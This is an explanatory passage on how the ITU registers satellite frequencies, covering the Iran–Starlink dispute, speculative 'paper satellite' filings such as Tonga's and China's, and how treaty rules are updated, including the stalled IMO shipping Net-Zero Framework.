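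A national regulator can also refuse an operator's request for spectrum. Two days later, the FCC turned down requests by SpaceX, Iridium and others for bands that competitors already occupied, partly because it expected interference, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Denies Satellite Firms' Requests for Spectrum Access* (2026).

### From an application to the Master Register

Only national administrations can file with the ITU, even for projects on or around the Moon. IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026) reports that ten countries have submitted filings for such projects so far.

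Suppose a company wants to run 100 internet satellites. It applies to an administration and describes the orbits, frequencies, transmitting power and area it plans to serve. The administration decides whether to sponsor the system and on what terms. It may ask for proof of funding.

The administration then sends the technical data to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau in Geneva, which charges a fee for the work. The Bureau checks the data, identifies countries whose systems might suffer interference, and publishes the filing for all governments to read. The Radio Regulations give the Bureau four months to publish a request for coordination, but in March 2026 it was taking 14 months, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

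Other governments normally have four months to respond to a filing, and in many cases they lose their chance to object if they stay silent. At Iran's request, the Bureau therefore began treating Iran as objecting to every filing dated 28 February 2026 or later that might affect it. By July Iran was again sending its own objections.

The sponsoring administration must seek agreement with the countries that object, a step called coordination. But the companies' engineers often work out the details, which might mean reducing the power, pointing a beam away from a neighbour's ground station or splitting a band between the two systems. The operator that filed later generally has to adapt its system to the one filed earlier, so an early filing date can be worth a lot of money.

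Once the plans are firm, the administration notifies the Bureau of the frequencies the system will use. The Bureau checks that the frequencies match the international table, which assigns each band to particular services such as broadcasting or satellite links, and that the administration has completed the required coordination. It then records them in the Master International Frequency Register (the Master Register). The system must start operating by a deadline, or the administration loses the entry.

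A favourable entry gives the system international recognition. Other administrations must take the system into account when they assign frequencies to their own operators, and a later system that causes it harmful interference must stop interfering. The entry doesn't give anyone ownership of a frequency or an orbit, or entitle the company to sell its service in any country.

The administration holds this right, and the company has only the rights its national licence gives it. Liechtenstein, for example, has a filing for the 3ECOM-1 constellation. The German start-up Rivada Space Networks first planned to use it, and the British company Open Cosmos later took Rivada's place, but the filing remained Liechtenstein's. When the operator needed more time in 2026, Liechtenstein had to ask for it, as ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records.

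### What companies can do inside the ITU

Companies can pay to join the ITU as Sector Members if their government approves. Their engineers can then submit papers and chair meetings in study groups alongside government officials. These groups work out, for instance, how much power one system can use before it interferes with another.

This gives companies influence over technical questions. In July 2026 the Radio Regulations Board, which decides how to apply the rules, dropped a planned rule on how far some satellites may stray from their filed orbits. It did so after hearing from Working Party 4A, one of the technical groups that satellite companies attend.

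Only member states can vote to change the Constitution or the Radio Regulations. Companies can send observers to the conferences that revise the Regulations. Many also send employees in national delegations, where they must support their government's position.

SpaceX wants to relax the international limits on signal power that protect satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Its own satellites fly much lower but use some of the same bands. Its competitors SES and Viasat fear that stronger SpaceX signals would interfere with their own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Still at Odds on Sharing Rules with SES, Viasat* (2026). The FCC loosened the limits inside the United States in April 2026. To change them elsewhere, the American government would have to persuade other governments at the ITU's 2027 conference, where the subject isn't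 on the agenda (Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026)).

The ITU also publishes thousands of technical standards, called Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a national law or the Radio Regulations make them compulsory. For example, no treaty requires phone makers to support H.264, a video format the ITU developed with two other standards bodies, but customers will struggle to watch videos online on a phone that lacks it. By contrast, a company that transmits on a frequency without a licence breaks the law of any country that has carried out its treaty duties.

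### Iran's complaint about Starlink

The Radio Regulations Board also considers disputes between governments. Member states elect its 12 members, and Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) describes it as an independent authority. Since March 2023 it has been dealing with Iran's complaint about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Norway is the administration responsible for the main Starlink filings in the case, and the United States appears on them as an "associated administration".

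Iran has never licensed Starlink. But smugglers have brought in an estimated 50,000 terminals, and protesters used them to organise when the authorities cut other communications, according to Tirone's *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (2026).

The case depends on both the licensing rule and an ITU resolution about ground terminals. The administration that filed the satellite system must, "to the extent practicable", limit the terminals to those authorised by the country where they operate. If that country reports unauthorised terminals, the country must do what it can to stop them, and the filing administration must cooperate as far as possible. These are obligations of conduct, so much of the argument has been about what SpaceX is able to do.

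De Selding reports in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* that the United States and Norway first replied that SpaceX hadn't authorised the use and that Iran's own government might be the user. They later pointed out that SpaceX didn't sell the service in Iran, that its contracts restricted where customers could use it, and that it had disabled the terminals Iran had identified. The United States added that it wasn't practical for an operator to check the location of every terminal.

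The Board didn't accept this, for reasons given in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*. Terminals in Iran had triggered a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested that the system was already checking their location. SpaceX had shut off terminals by location in other countries, including more than 2,500 in one area. Other satellite operators had described in Working Party 4A how they disabled unauthorised terminals.

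The legal argument was more evenly balanced than the technical one. In 2025 the Board conceded that the resolution doesn't explicitly require an operator to locate terminals and switch them off, but held that it implicitly requires an operator to do so if it can. The United States disagreed with that reading. Norway refused to enforce the Board's decisions against SpaceX without an explicit requirement.

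In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had failed to comply with its obligations, but concluded that it had no power to suspend a system's frequency rights for this kind of breach. Iran asked for a suspension anyway, and neither Norway nor the United States replied at the Board's meeting that summer. The Board repeated its earlier requests and decided to report the problem to the 2027 conference, where governments could change the rules. In October, Iran summoned Norway's ambassador and handed him a protest note (Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*).

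A government that ignores the ITU can sometimes lose a frequency registration. At the same summer meeting, the Board ordered the Bureau to delete a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, from the Master Register. The Bureau had asked China to prove that a satellite was using the frequencies and had sent two reminders, but China never answered. The Board could act because the Radio Regulations let it cancel entries that nobody is using. This power doesn't help Iran against Starlink, which is plainly in use.

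Iran has also tried to block the service itself. Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* reports an Iranian official's claim that jamming and similar methods disrupted about 80% of Starlink's data packets in the country during unrest in December, though the official had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Why most operators comply anyway

Starlink in Iran is an unusual test because Iran's complaint isn't about interference. Smuggled terminals don't degrade SpaceX's signals, so the company has no technical reason to cut them off. The American government has little reason to help Iran block them.

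Most operators that interfere with their neighbours' signals can expect interference in return. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a satellite that has to work for 15 years, and its investors will want to know that no one with an earlier filing can make it change frequency. Manufacturers build phones and dishes for the bands that most countries use, so an operator that picks other bands may have no equipment to sell.

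Unlike the ITU, national regulators can punish a company by fining it, as the FCC did with Swarm, or by taking away its licence. A satellite company needs permission in each country where it sells, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with many regulators.

These incentives are much weaker when one side bears all the harm. FM stations in Italy have long interfered with stations in neighbouring countries. An Italian station can reach more listeners by using a frequency that its government never agreed with the neighbours, while the stations that lose listeners are across the border. In July 2026 the Board again urged Italy to shut down such stations and stop licensing them, and said it was deeply disappointed by the lack of progress. The European Commission has also opened proceedings against Italy, which may have more effect because EU courts can impose fines.

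Coordination also fails when governments interfere on purpose. Lithuania has reported continuing disruption to satellite navigation and mobile networks near its border with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and Russia hasn't answered. Russia accuses Ukraine of jamming one of its television satellites. The Board has urged Russia and Ukraine to stop, but a government that jams signals for military reasons is unlikely to care about losing goodwill at the ITU.

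It is hard to measure exactly how common compliance is. The Master Register contains more than a million frequency assignments, and only a handful of interference disputes reach each Board meeting. That caseload understates the amount of interference, because operators settle many problems directly and some governments may not bother to complain. The fact that thousands of satellites and many more ground transmitters share the spectrum every day and mostly work is better evidence of compliance.

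### Filing through several countries

A satellite company can file through a country other than the one where it has its headquarters. Administrations differ in what they charge, how quickly they act and how much proof of funding they require. Some also hold old filings with early dates, which can be more attractive than a new filing at home. A company may use several administrations for different frequencies or orbits, or in case one filing runs into trouble. It may also want the goodwill of a government whose territory suits its ground stations.

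This can make an administration responsible for satellites it knows little about. Germany, for instance, held a filing for the COURIER-3 system, which relied on two satellites of the Canadian company Kepler. Germany told the Bureau that the system had stopped operating in November 2024, when the satellites left orbit. The Bureau noticed that they had been far from their filed orbits since March of that year. Germany accepted the earlier date, and the Bureau didn't penalise Germany for reporting late because the Bureau believed it had acted in good faith.

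A satellite company's choice of administration resembles a shipowner's choice of flag, and a small state may likewise sponsor a system it has little capacity to supervise. But a lenient administration can't give the company access to customers in other countries, since every country licenses the terminals on its own territory. This safeguard works well for large ground stations but less well for portable dishes.

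When an operator works through several governments, it can also be unclear which one is responsible. In the Starlink case, the Board at first told both Norway and the United States to act. In late 2025 it decided that an associated administration has no obligations under the Radio Regulations, because it is named on the filing only for information. By March 2026 the Board was again making demands of the United States, after noting that the American government had itself filed for other frequencies that support Starlink.

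## Paper satellites: reserving orbits and frequencies without building

A system filed early with the ITU has priority over systems filed later, even if nobody has built it. The filing doesn't prove that the sponsor has the money or a rocket. A paper satellite is a system filed with the ITU that its sponsor can't build as described or doesn't seriously intend to.

### Why sponsors file for satellites they may never build

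Some filings are bluffs. A company may ask for far more satellites than it means to launch to impress investors, or a government may file to complicate a rival's plans. Speculators want an early filing date so that they can lease or sell its use to someone who will build. Other sponsors intend to build but run out of money or find the engineering too hard. Many companies probably fall somewhere between bluffing and firmly intending to build. *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes "spectrum warehousing", in which a company files for rights that it hopes to use later if demand grows or more investors appear.

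These filings can look identical when they reach Geneva, so the ITU has to judge sponsors by what they do afterwards.

Filing is attractive because it costs far less than building. Suppose a filing costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of securing a priority date worth $10 million. It brings in $500,000 on average, so it is worth making even though 19 out of 20 such filings will fail. A scheme that gave AI computing quotas to whoever claimed them first would encourage speculative claims in the same way.

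A satellite that doesn't exist can't suffer interference, so a later operator can sometimes launch without the earlier filer's agreement. But the later operator would have to give way if the earlier system were ever launched, which may deter investors.

### Tonga's sixteen slots

The best-known case began in 1987, when an American satellite entrepreneur, Mats Nilson, started lobbying the king of Tonga to claim positions in geostationary orbit. Satellites using the same frequencies had to stay two degrees apart, which left room for 180 slots around the equator (Van Fossen, 1999, *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*). Nilson had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then dominated international satellite links, and had noticed that it wasn't claiming slots over Asia and the Pacific.

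In 1985 the FCC had withdrawn its permission for his American company's satellites because the company had not secured enough money to build them. The ITU, however, didn't ask governments for proof of funds, and it charged nothing for a filing.

On 23 March 1990 Tonga, with about 100,000 people and no satellites, claimed 16 orbital slots, almost 9% of the world total. Tongasat, a private company part-owned by the king's daughter, was to lease them out for about $2 million each per year. Intelsat asked the ITU to change its rules to stop the plan. Five of Intelsat's member countries complained that Tonga wanted to hold the slots until it could lease them at a speculative profit. In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep only six of the slots, but it soon added three more.

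Tongasat did find customers. Rimsat, an American-run company registered in the Caribbean, leased slots and filled them with cheap Russian satellites, the first of which arrived in August 1993. Rimsat went bankrupt in 1995, and its Russian supplier took back the satellites. A Chinese-owned satellite, Apstar 1, moved into another Tongan slot in 1994 after complaints that its original position would cause interference, and its owners began paying Tonga. Indonesia put a satellite into one of Tonga's slots in 1992, and the two countries argued over that slot for more than five years.

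Tonga was speculating, but real satellites did operate in some of its slots, and capacity on them could cost less than half the normal price. Van Fossen thinks most of the countries that opposed Tongasat objected mainly to these prices, so their complaints about hoarding may have been partly an attempt to protect their own operators. Ordinary Tongans gained less, and in 1998 Tongasat couldn't say how much it had paid the government.

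The slots kept their value for decades. In June 2014 Tonga's cabinet agreed to sell its lease on two of them to APT, a company in Hong Kong and Singapore, according to the news magazine Matangi Tonga.

### Asking to see the contracts

In 1997, partly in response to speculative filings, governments adopted a "due diligence" rule, which is unrelated to the legal standard of the same name. It requires an administration to disclose information about its satellites, including the manufacturer, the number ordered, the launch company and the expected launch dates (ITU, 2022). If the administration doesn't submit this information, the frequency rights lapse.

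This should be a good test, since a manufacturer's order is much harder to produce than a description of an orbit. But the ITU's published rule sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of the seven years a sponsor has to start using its frequencies. By then the sponsor needs a satellite in orbit anyway, so other operators learn little from the disclosure that they couldn't find out by looking. Falle and colleagues point out that the rule also leaves out some frequency bands.

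An earlier deadline would expose more paper satellites, but it would also hurt newcomers who intend to build. Investors may refuse to fund a satellite until the company has a filing, and the company can't sign a manufacturing contract until it has their money.

### Charging for a filing

The ITU's Council, which governs the organisation between its main conferences, also decided in 1997 to charge fees for processing satellite filings. The Bureau cancels a filing if nobody pays. According to Falle and colleagues, the fees eventually reduced speculation in geostationary slots somewhat, but member states rejected fees designed to discourage it. ITU's *Decision 482* (2012) repeats the principle that the fees may recover no more than the actual cost of processing.

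The ITU secretariat admits in its report *Satellite Network Filings* (2026) that the fees have fallen short of even these costs since 2021 because filings have become more numerous and complex. Member states' general contributions have made up the difference, so a government in Kenya or Peru is helping to pay for examining other countries' giant constellations.

Each member state also gets one free filing a year and can choose which one, so a country with many filings naturally picks the most expensive. The secretariat reports that developing countries sometimes use their free filing in arrangements with large satellite companies from rich countries. It has suggested either making each state's cheapest filing the free one, which would have raised an extra CHF 989,166 in 2024, or limiting free filings to poorer countries. The Council raised fees temporarily in 2025, and a new method of setting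 them is due to start in 2028.

Higher fees would make the budget fairer, but fees that only cover costs are unlikely to stop speculation. The secretariat puts the full cost of processing satellite filings at about CHF 15.8 million a year. Even if one sponsor of 96,714 satellites paid all of it, the charge would be only about CHF 163 per satellite. The spectrum journalist Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, asks whether it is time for market-based fees instead. These could reflect the spectrum's value and would deter many more filings, but they would also favour SpaceX over a start-up or a small state.

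### Seven years to launch something

A sponsor normally has seven years from its filing to bring the frequencies into use, which means placing a satellite that can transmit or receive on them in the orbit it described. If it doesn't, it loses its claim.

This rule is weak for geostationary slots because almost any satellite satisfies it. Tonga moved an ageing satellite to its slot at 70 degrees East and renamed it Esiafi-1. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) noted that doubters could call the satellite a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away. A single satellite can also hold several slots in turn if it has enough fuel to move between them.

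The rule was much weaker for constellations. Zhang's ITU presentation on satellites outside geostationary orbit, *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (2022), explains that one satellite in one orbital plane (a ring of satellites following the same path) is enough to bring a whole constellation into use. A company could file for 5,000 satellites, launch one in the seventh year and keep its priority for the other 4,999.

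### The 2019 milestones

Governments closed part of this gap at a 2019 conference in Egypt. They agreed that large constellations in certain bands, including those that satellite internet companies use most, would have to deploy 10% of their satellites within two years, 50% within five and all within seven (ITU 2019).

Resolution 35, which created the milestones, counts the two, five and seven years from the end of the original seven-year period. The deadlines therefore fall at years 9, 12 and 14, as Forrester (2026) correctly reports in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, and a company doesn't bring them forward by launching its first satellite early. China Daily's *Multiple satellite filings demonstrate transparency, responsibility and ambition* (2026) gives the three periods without a starting point, so a reader might assume that they run from the filing.

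The Chinese constellation CTC-1, filed at the end of December 2025, shows how much time this allows. It would have 96,714 satellites in 3,660 orbital planes. Public reports don't list its frequency bands, but if the milestones apply to them, the deadlines are as follows.

| Requirement | Years after filing | Deadline | Satellites in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring into use | 7 | End of 2032 | 1 |
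| 10% | 9 | End of 2034 | 9,672 |
| 50% | 12 | End of 2037 | 48,357 |
| 100% | 14 | End of 2039 | 96,714 |

Meeting these deadlines would be very difficult. China would have to add 38,685 satellites in the three years after the 10% milestone, or almost 13,000 a year, and then about 24,000 a year for two years. SpaceX, which launches far more satellites than anyone else, put up about 2,300 in 2025, according to Hill. China Daily mentions Chinese factories that can make 1,000 satellites a year. One such factory would miss the 10% milestone even if it built only CTC-1 satellites from the day of the filing.

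If a sponsor misses a milestone, its administration has to shrink the filing based on the number of satellites in orbit. The filing can cover ten times that number at the 10% milestone, twice that number at the 50% milestone, and only the number itself at the end. If CTC-1 had 4,000 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, its filing would shrink to 40,000. If it had 8,000 three years later, the filing would shrink to 16,000, and if it finished with 10,000, to 10,000. The smaller system can keep its original priority date if the changes don't increase interference.

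This is lenient toward companies that fall short in good faith, since one that builds a tenth of its constellation can keep operating that tenth. But it also means there is almost no penalty for exaggerating. A company that wants 10,000 satellites loses nothing by filing for 100,000, and it gains room to grow if business is good. Other operators have to plan around the larger number for nine years before the first cut.

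### Over a million satellites

Falle and colleagues tried to measure the scale of this practice by searching the ITU's database for constellations of ten or more satellites filed between 2017 and 2022. They tried to exclude repeated filings for the same constellation. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating. Eight of the constellations had more than 10,000 satellites each.

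One filing accounts for about a third of the million satellites. In September 2021 Rwanda filed for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites. Press reports linked it to E-Space, a French company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for a separate E-Space constellation of 116,640 satellites, and a trade report at the time said the Rwandan network had been scaled back. Falle and colleagues don't accuse Rwanda of bad faith, because filing can be a small country's way into the satellite industry. They expect most of the million satellites never to fly, so the count is better evidence of how easy it is to file than of how crowded orbit will become.

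More than 900,000 of the satellites were filed after governments had agreed on the milestones, and Falle and colleagues conclude that the new rule did little to deter speculation. That seems right, but the count can't show whether the milestones will remove paper satellites later, because a constellation filed in 2020 has until 2029 to deploy 10% of its satellites.

### ITU filings and American licence applications

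News reports often mix ITU filings, which establish a place in the international queue, with companies' applications to the FCC for an American licence. The same satellites can appear in both, so adding the numbers would count some twice.

| Constellation | Satellites | Submitted to | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnamon-937 | 337,320 | ITU, by Rwanda | 2021 |
| SpaceX system | 29,998 | ITU, by Tonga | 2023 |
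| CTC-1 | 96,714 | ITU, by China | 2025 |
| CTC-2 | 96,714 | ITU, by China | 2025 |
| Starlink Gen3 | 100,000 | FCC, by SpaceX | 2026 |

CTC-1 and CTC-2 account for most of the roughly 203,000 satellites that China filed for in the last week of December 2025. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called them the largest constellation filings on record, although the Rwandan filing was larger than both combined. CTC-1 is further along. Maruccia, in *China seeks approval to launch massive orbital satellite constellation*, reports that China had requested coordination for CTC-1 but had only sent in advance information about CTC-2. In June 2026 Forrester reported Chinese filings for 244,000 satellites but did not make clear how many were new.

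Besides the filing through Tonga, SpaceX asked the FCC in July 2026 for permission to launch 100,000 third-generation Starlink satellites (Jewett, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*, 2026). The company has also talked of putting a million data centres in orbit. By July, FCC applications from all companies covered more than 1.7 million satellites, according to *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026).

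### China's defence and its critics

An expert at China's radio regulator defended the filings as routine in Xinhua's *Satellite network filings with ITU are routine procedural steps* (2026), saying that every operator has to file years before launch, that several countries had filed for more than 100,000 satellites, and that sponsors often adjust the size of a system later. China Daily added that orbits are scarce and go to whoever files first, so a country that waits may find the best ones occupied. It described the filings as "commitment rather than speculation" and pointed to China's growing launch capacity.

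Much of this is accurate. Rwanda and France had both filed for more than 100,000 satellites, and the rules reward early filing. But the two defences don't fit together well, because 96,714 isn't much of a commitment if China expects to adjust the number later. The existing fleet doesn't support the claim either, since Qianfan, China's main rival to Starlink, had only about 200 satellites in orbit by June 2026.

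Critics also point out that the institute sponsoring CTC-1 and CTC-2 formally registered in China on 30 December 2025, one day after the filings. Hill warns that a sponsor could hold spectrum for up to 14 years under the current rules.

The lawyer Evan Grey goes further in an opinion article for SatNews (2026), arguing that a state institute can keep a claim going for decades, while private speculators eventually have to satisfy investors. The rules also limit the total interference that low-orbit satellites may cause to geostationary ones. Grey thinks the filings could use up that allowance, which would force American engineers to design around signals that nobody transmits.

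The second claim is probably overstated. Falle and colleagues report that companies split constellations into several filings because each part can pass a power test that the whole would fail. SpaceX used about 22 filings for its second-generation system. If the ITU checks filings separately, a Chinese filing doesn't directly reduce the power SpaceX may transmit. The duty to coordinate with an earlier filer is a more serious burden.

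Grey acknowledges that Western companies used Tonga and Rwanda in this way before China did, and that a queue based on filing dates protects the American firms that could afford to launch early. This makes it difficult for Western governments to call for stricter rules that don't also cover their own companies.

### What the 2027 conference may change

The next world radio conference is in Shanghai in October and November 2027. Its agenda has a standing item on satellite filing procedures, which gives governments a chance to tighten the milestones. They could, for example, require the first 10% sooner or cut a filing more sharply when its sponsor misses a deadline. The conference can't make large filings more expensive itself, because the Council sets the fees.

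Falle and colleagues suggest limits on the number of satellites in a constellation or in the most desirable orbits, higher fees for large filings, and bonds that sponsors get back once they have removed their satellites from orbit. A bond of $10,000 per satellite would tie up $967 million for CTC-1 but only $1 million for a system of 100 satellites. Such a bond would probably deter private speculators more than a government that can afford to leave the money on deposit in Geneva.

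Large reforms look unlikely in 2027. The conference works by consensus, and China and the United States, which have filed for more constellations than anyone else, both have reasons to resist a cap. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, written for an American technology think tank, Kane and Scherer (2026) want the United States to concentrate on loosening power limits and on links between satellites and phones, and they expect China to use its position as host against American interests. Wright and Falle, in *One million paper satellites*, think new fees or limits may have to wait until the following conference, in 2031.

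Governments would also have to decide whether stricter rules covered filings the ITU had already received. If they exempted those filings, sponsors would have a strong incentive to submit as many new ones as possible before the rules changed.

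## How the rules are updated without a new treaty

Limits on chemicals, ships and satellites go out of date long before governments can negotiate a new treaty and wait for every state to ratify it. Each of the three regimes therefore has a quicker way to change its detailed rules.

| Procedure | Who decides, and by what majority | How a state can stay out | Time from decision to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
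| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, by consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of those voting | Only by leaving the treaty | Six months after the UN notifies the parties |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | The parties, by the same two-thirds, and then each government separately | By not ratifying | 26 months for the Kigali Amendment, and longer for late ratifiers |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS and MARPOL) | The parties, by two-thirds of those voting | By objecting before a set date | Usually 18 to 24 months |
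| Revision of the Radio Regulations | ITU member states, by simple majority but in practice by consensus | By entering a reservation | 13 months for the 2019 revision |

### Tightening a limit or adding a chemical

An adjustment can change the limits on chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already covers, or a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The parties adjusted the CFC schedule twice. The treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, requires the secretariat to send out a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Under the 1987 text, that two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption, which favoured the biggest users of CFCs. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat records that the parties replaced this condition in 1990 with separate majorities among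 developing countries and among the other parties, so either group can now block an adjustment.

An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. The proposals for the 1996 phase-out of CFCs had to reach governments by May 1992. The parties agreed to them in Copenhagen that November, and the new limits became binding on 22 September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

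Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Treating new chemicals differently from tighter limits seems fair, because a state that accepted limits on CFCs knew those limits might tighten but never agreed to limit HFCs. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, after more than 20 parties had ratified it. The United States did not ratify it until October 2022, almost two years after Congress passed the AIM Act to carry out the same cuts. More than half of the 13 years between the first proposal and US ratification passed before the parties adopted the amendment, so ratification accounts for only part of the delay.

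### Silence as consent in shipping

Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. Many governments probably had no objection but never got round to accepting them.

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. For MARPOL, a committee of IMO's member states first approves a draft by simple majority. The draft then circulates for six months before the parties to the relevant part of the convention vote on adopting it. IMO says adoption needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

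Parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that didn't object.

For example, the committee approved a draft rule in April 2016 requiring large ships to report their fuel consumption. It adopted the rule that October, and the IMO resolution set 1 September 2017 as the date on which silence would count as acceptance. The rule took effect in March 2018, less than two years after the committee approved the draft.

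If a state objects to a MARPOL amendment, ports in other countries can still hold its ships to the new rule. The objecting state counts as a non-party for that amendment, and the principle of no more favourable treatment lets ports apply the rule to non-parties' ships.

### Radio conferences

The ITU revises the Radio Regulations at a World Radiocommunication Conference every three to four years. Each conference proposes the agenda for the next one, which gives engineers time to study the questions but makes it hard to raise anything new. When a government signs the revised regulations, it can enter a reservation declaring that it won't accept a particular change. It can also ask for a footnote to the frequency table that lets it use a band differently from its neighbours. Here too, silence eventually counts as consent, because a state that hasn't told the ITU its decision within three years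 of a revision taking effect is bound by it.

The deployment milestones for satellite constellations went through this process. Governments asked for studies at the 2015 conference, adopted the milestones in November 2019 and brought them into force on 1 January 2021. The milestones took effect quickly once governments had decided, but a proposal that just misses one conference may have to wait four years for the next.

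### What the Net-Zero Framework would require of ships

In 2025, governments tried to use tacit acceptance for a much more expensive change. IMO's Net-Zero Framework would add a chapter on greenhouse gases to MARPOL's Annex VI, which deals with air pollution. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which IMO (2025) says emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide.

The framework would limit the greenhouse gas that a ship's fuel releases per unit of energy, counting everything from extracting the fuel to burning it. The average is now 93.3 grams per megajoule. Each ship would have two targets. According to Sidley's *The International Maritime Organization Net-Zero Framework* (2025), the base target requires a 4% cut by 2028 and 30% by 2035, and the stricter target requires 17% and 43% by the same dates. A ship that missed a target would have to pay for its excess emissions,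 at $100 a tonne between the two targets and $380 a tonne above the base target, at least until 2030.

A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of average fuel in 2028 would release about 400 million megajoules of energy. The base target is 89.6 grams of greenhouse gas per megajoule, and the stricter one is 77.4. The ship would exceed the base target by about 1,490 tonnes, which would cost $567,000. Another 4,850 tonnes would fall between the two targets and cost $485,000. The total of about $1.05 million would add roughly 15% to the ship's fuel bill at recent Rotterdam prices.

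A ship that beats the stricter target would earn credits, which its owner could sell to the owner of a dirtier ship or save for up to two years. Payments from ships that miss their targets would go into a fund that rewards ships using very clean fuels and helps developing countries pay for the transition.

### From approval to adjournment

IMO's committee normally decides by consensus, but in April 2025 Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the draft (UCL, 2025). Sixty-three states voted for it and 16 against. The Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *How the IMO Process Works for the NZF* adds that 24 abstained and 15 of the 118 eligible states were absent. The United States had walked out that week and urged others to follow, calling carbon pricing "blatantly unfair", according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*.

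Approving the framework needed only a simple majority, but its supporters had 80% of the votes cast. That share would have been enough to adopt it in October, although only parties to Annex VI could vote then.

The United States spent the months in between trying to change governments' minds. Shortly before the October meeting, three members of the US cabinet warned that countries supporting the framework could face port bans, extra port fees, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on officials. These threats were serious for countries like Liberia and Panama, whose registries depend on their ships having access to American ports.

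At the meeting, opponents also attacked the use of tacit acceptance. MARPOL lets the parties choose explicit acceptance instead, which would have required two-thirds of them (72 of 108), with at least half of the world's tonnage, to accept the framework formally. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, points out that the text contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance. Under the explicit procedure, some requirements might have taken effect after their own deadlines or not at all.

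The parties voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year without voting on that question. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia proposed the motion, while Offshore Energy (2025) reports that Singapore proposed it and Saudi Arabia called the vote. Some states that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay, and Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

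Not all of those 57 votes were against the framework, but 36 of the same 106 votes would have been enough to defeat adoption, whereas adjournment needed a simple majority. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that even after adoption, states with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned the framework by objecting in writing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, so they could probably have done so with one or two other large registries.

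### The arguments for and against the framework

The United States argues that the framework would force owners to buy expensive fuels that are not widely available, and that this would raise the price of goods for consumers. In March 2026 it asked IMO to stop considering the framework. According to the National Law Review (2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers say that a measure with so many opponents lacks the consensus it needs to work, and that it could widen inequalities between countries. These countries have an interest in selling oil, but BIMCO, which wants global rules, also says that the required fuels are scarce and likely to be very expensive.

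Some governments also object on legal grounds that MARPOL, as a pollution convention, isn't the place for a fund that collects mandatory payments. IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could use MARPOL for this if they chose to.

The EU, China, Brazil and many small island states have backed the framework. Its supporters argue that ships last for decades, so every year of delay adds vessels that will burn oil into the 2050s. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) adds that delay holds back investment in clean fuels and ports. Island states had wanted a flat levy on all emissions and already saw the framework as a compromise. Many shipping companies would accept a single global rule because they fear having to follow different regional ones. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal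 Is Delayed Again* reports that some owners who invested heavily in ships powered by natural gas have sided with the opponents.

### Deferral into 2027

In spring 2026 the committee left the framework unchanged but invited governments to propose amendments. Talks in November produced no agreed text. IMO had set aside 4 December to resume the adjourned session and possibly vote, but according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), the committee took that day for further negotiation instead.

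Governments at the meeting postponed adoption until October 2027, as Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports. They also approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline would start with one target instead of two and leave the size of the cuts open. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Because those investments could earn a return, a shipowner might profit from missing the target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this would work.

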